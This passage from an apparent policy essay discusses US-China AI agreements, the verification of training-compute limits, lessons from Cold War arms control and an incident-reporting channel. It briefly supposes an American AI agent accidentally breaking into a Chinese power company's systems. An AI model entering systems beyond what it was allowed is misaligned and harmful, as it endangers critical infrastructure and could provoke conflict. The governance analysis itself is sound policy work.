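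The race argument gives no reason to put off the first three. It is a serious objection to long waits and limits on training, but even in those cases it supports seeking an agreement between countries at least as much as it supports governing later. Yao and colleagues suggest starting with reciprocal prohibitions on dangers that cross borders, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of models, and setting red lines for loss of control and for AI attacks on power grids and financial systems. They also think shared test methods and incident reports would be a politically easier place to start.

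Checking that countries obey a limit on training compute is possible but getting harder. A run of 10^26 operations would take roughly 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about 100 days, if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. With cooling, they would use around 40 megawatts. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a site that size, but not what its computers are doing, so inspectors would also need to see the computers' logs. If better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of ten, about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts would be enough, and the site would look like any ordinary data center. Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 stayed below 10^26 operations suggests this is already a problem. An agreement based on computing power would need regular revision, and whistleblowers and resident inspectors would matter more as sites got smaller.

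Agreements without inspections have failed badly. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Arms control worked better when the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles by satellite, and later when inspectors could visit the bases.

The incident channel needs much less trust, because either government can use it without revealing how its models work. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's systems, a quick call could stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But the call helps only if the other government answers, and in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a call from the American defense secretary to his Chinese counterpart. The two governments could reduce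 the risk of a refused call by agreeing in advance which incidents each must report, starting with any case in which a model enters a computer system in the other country.
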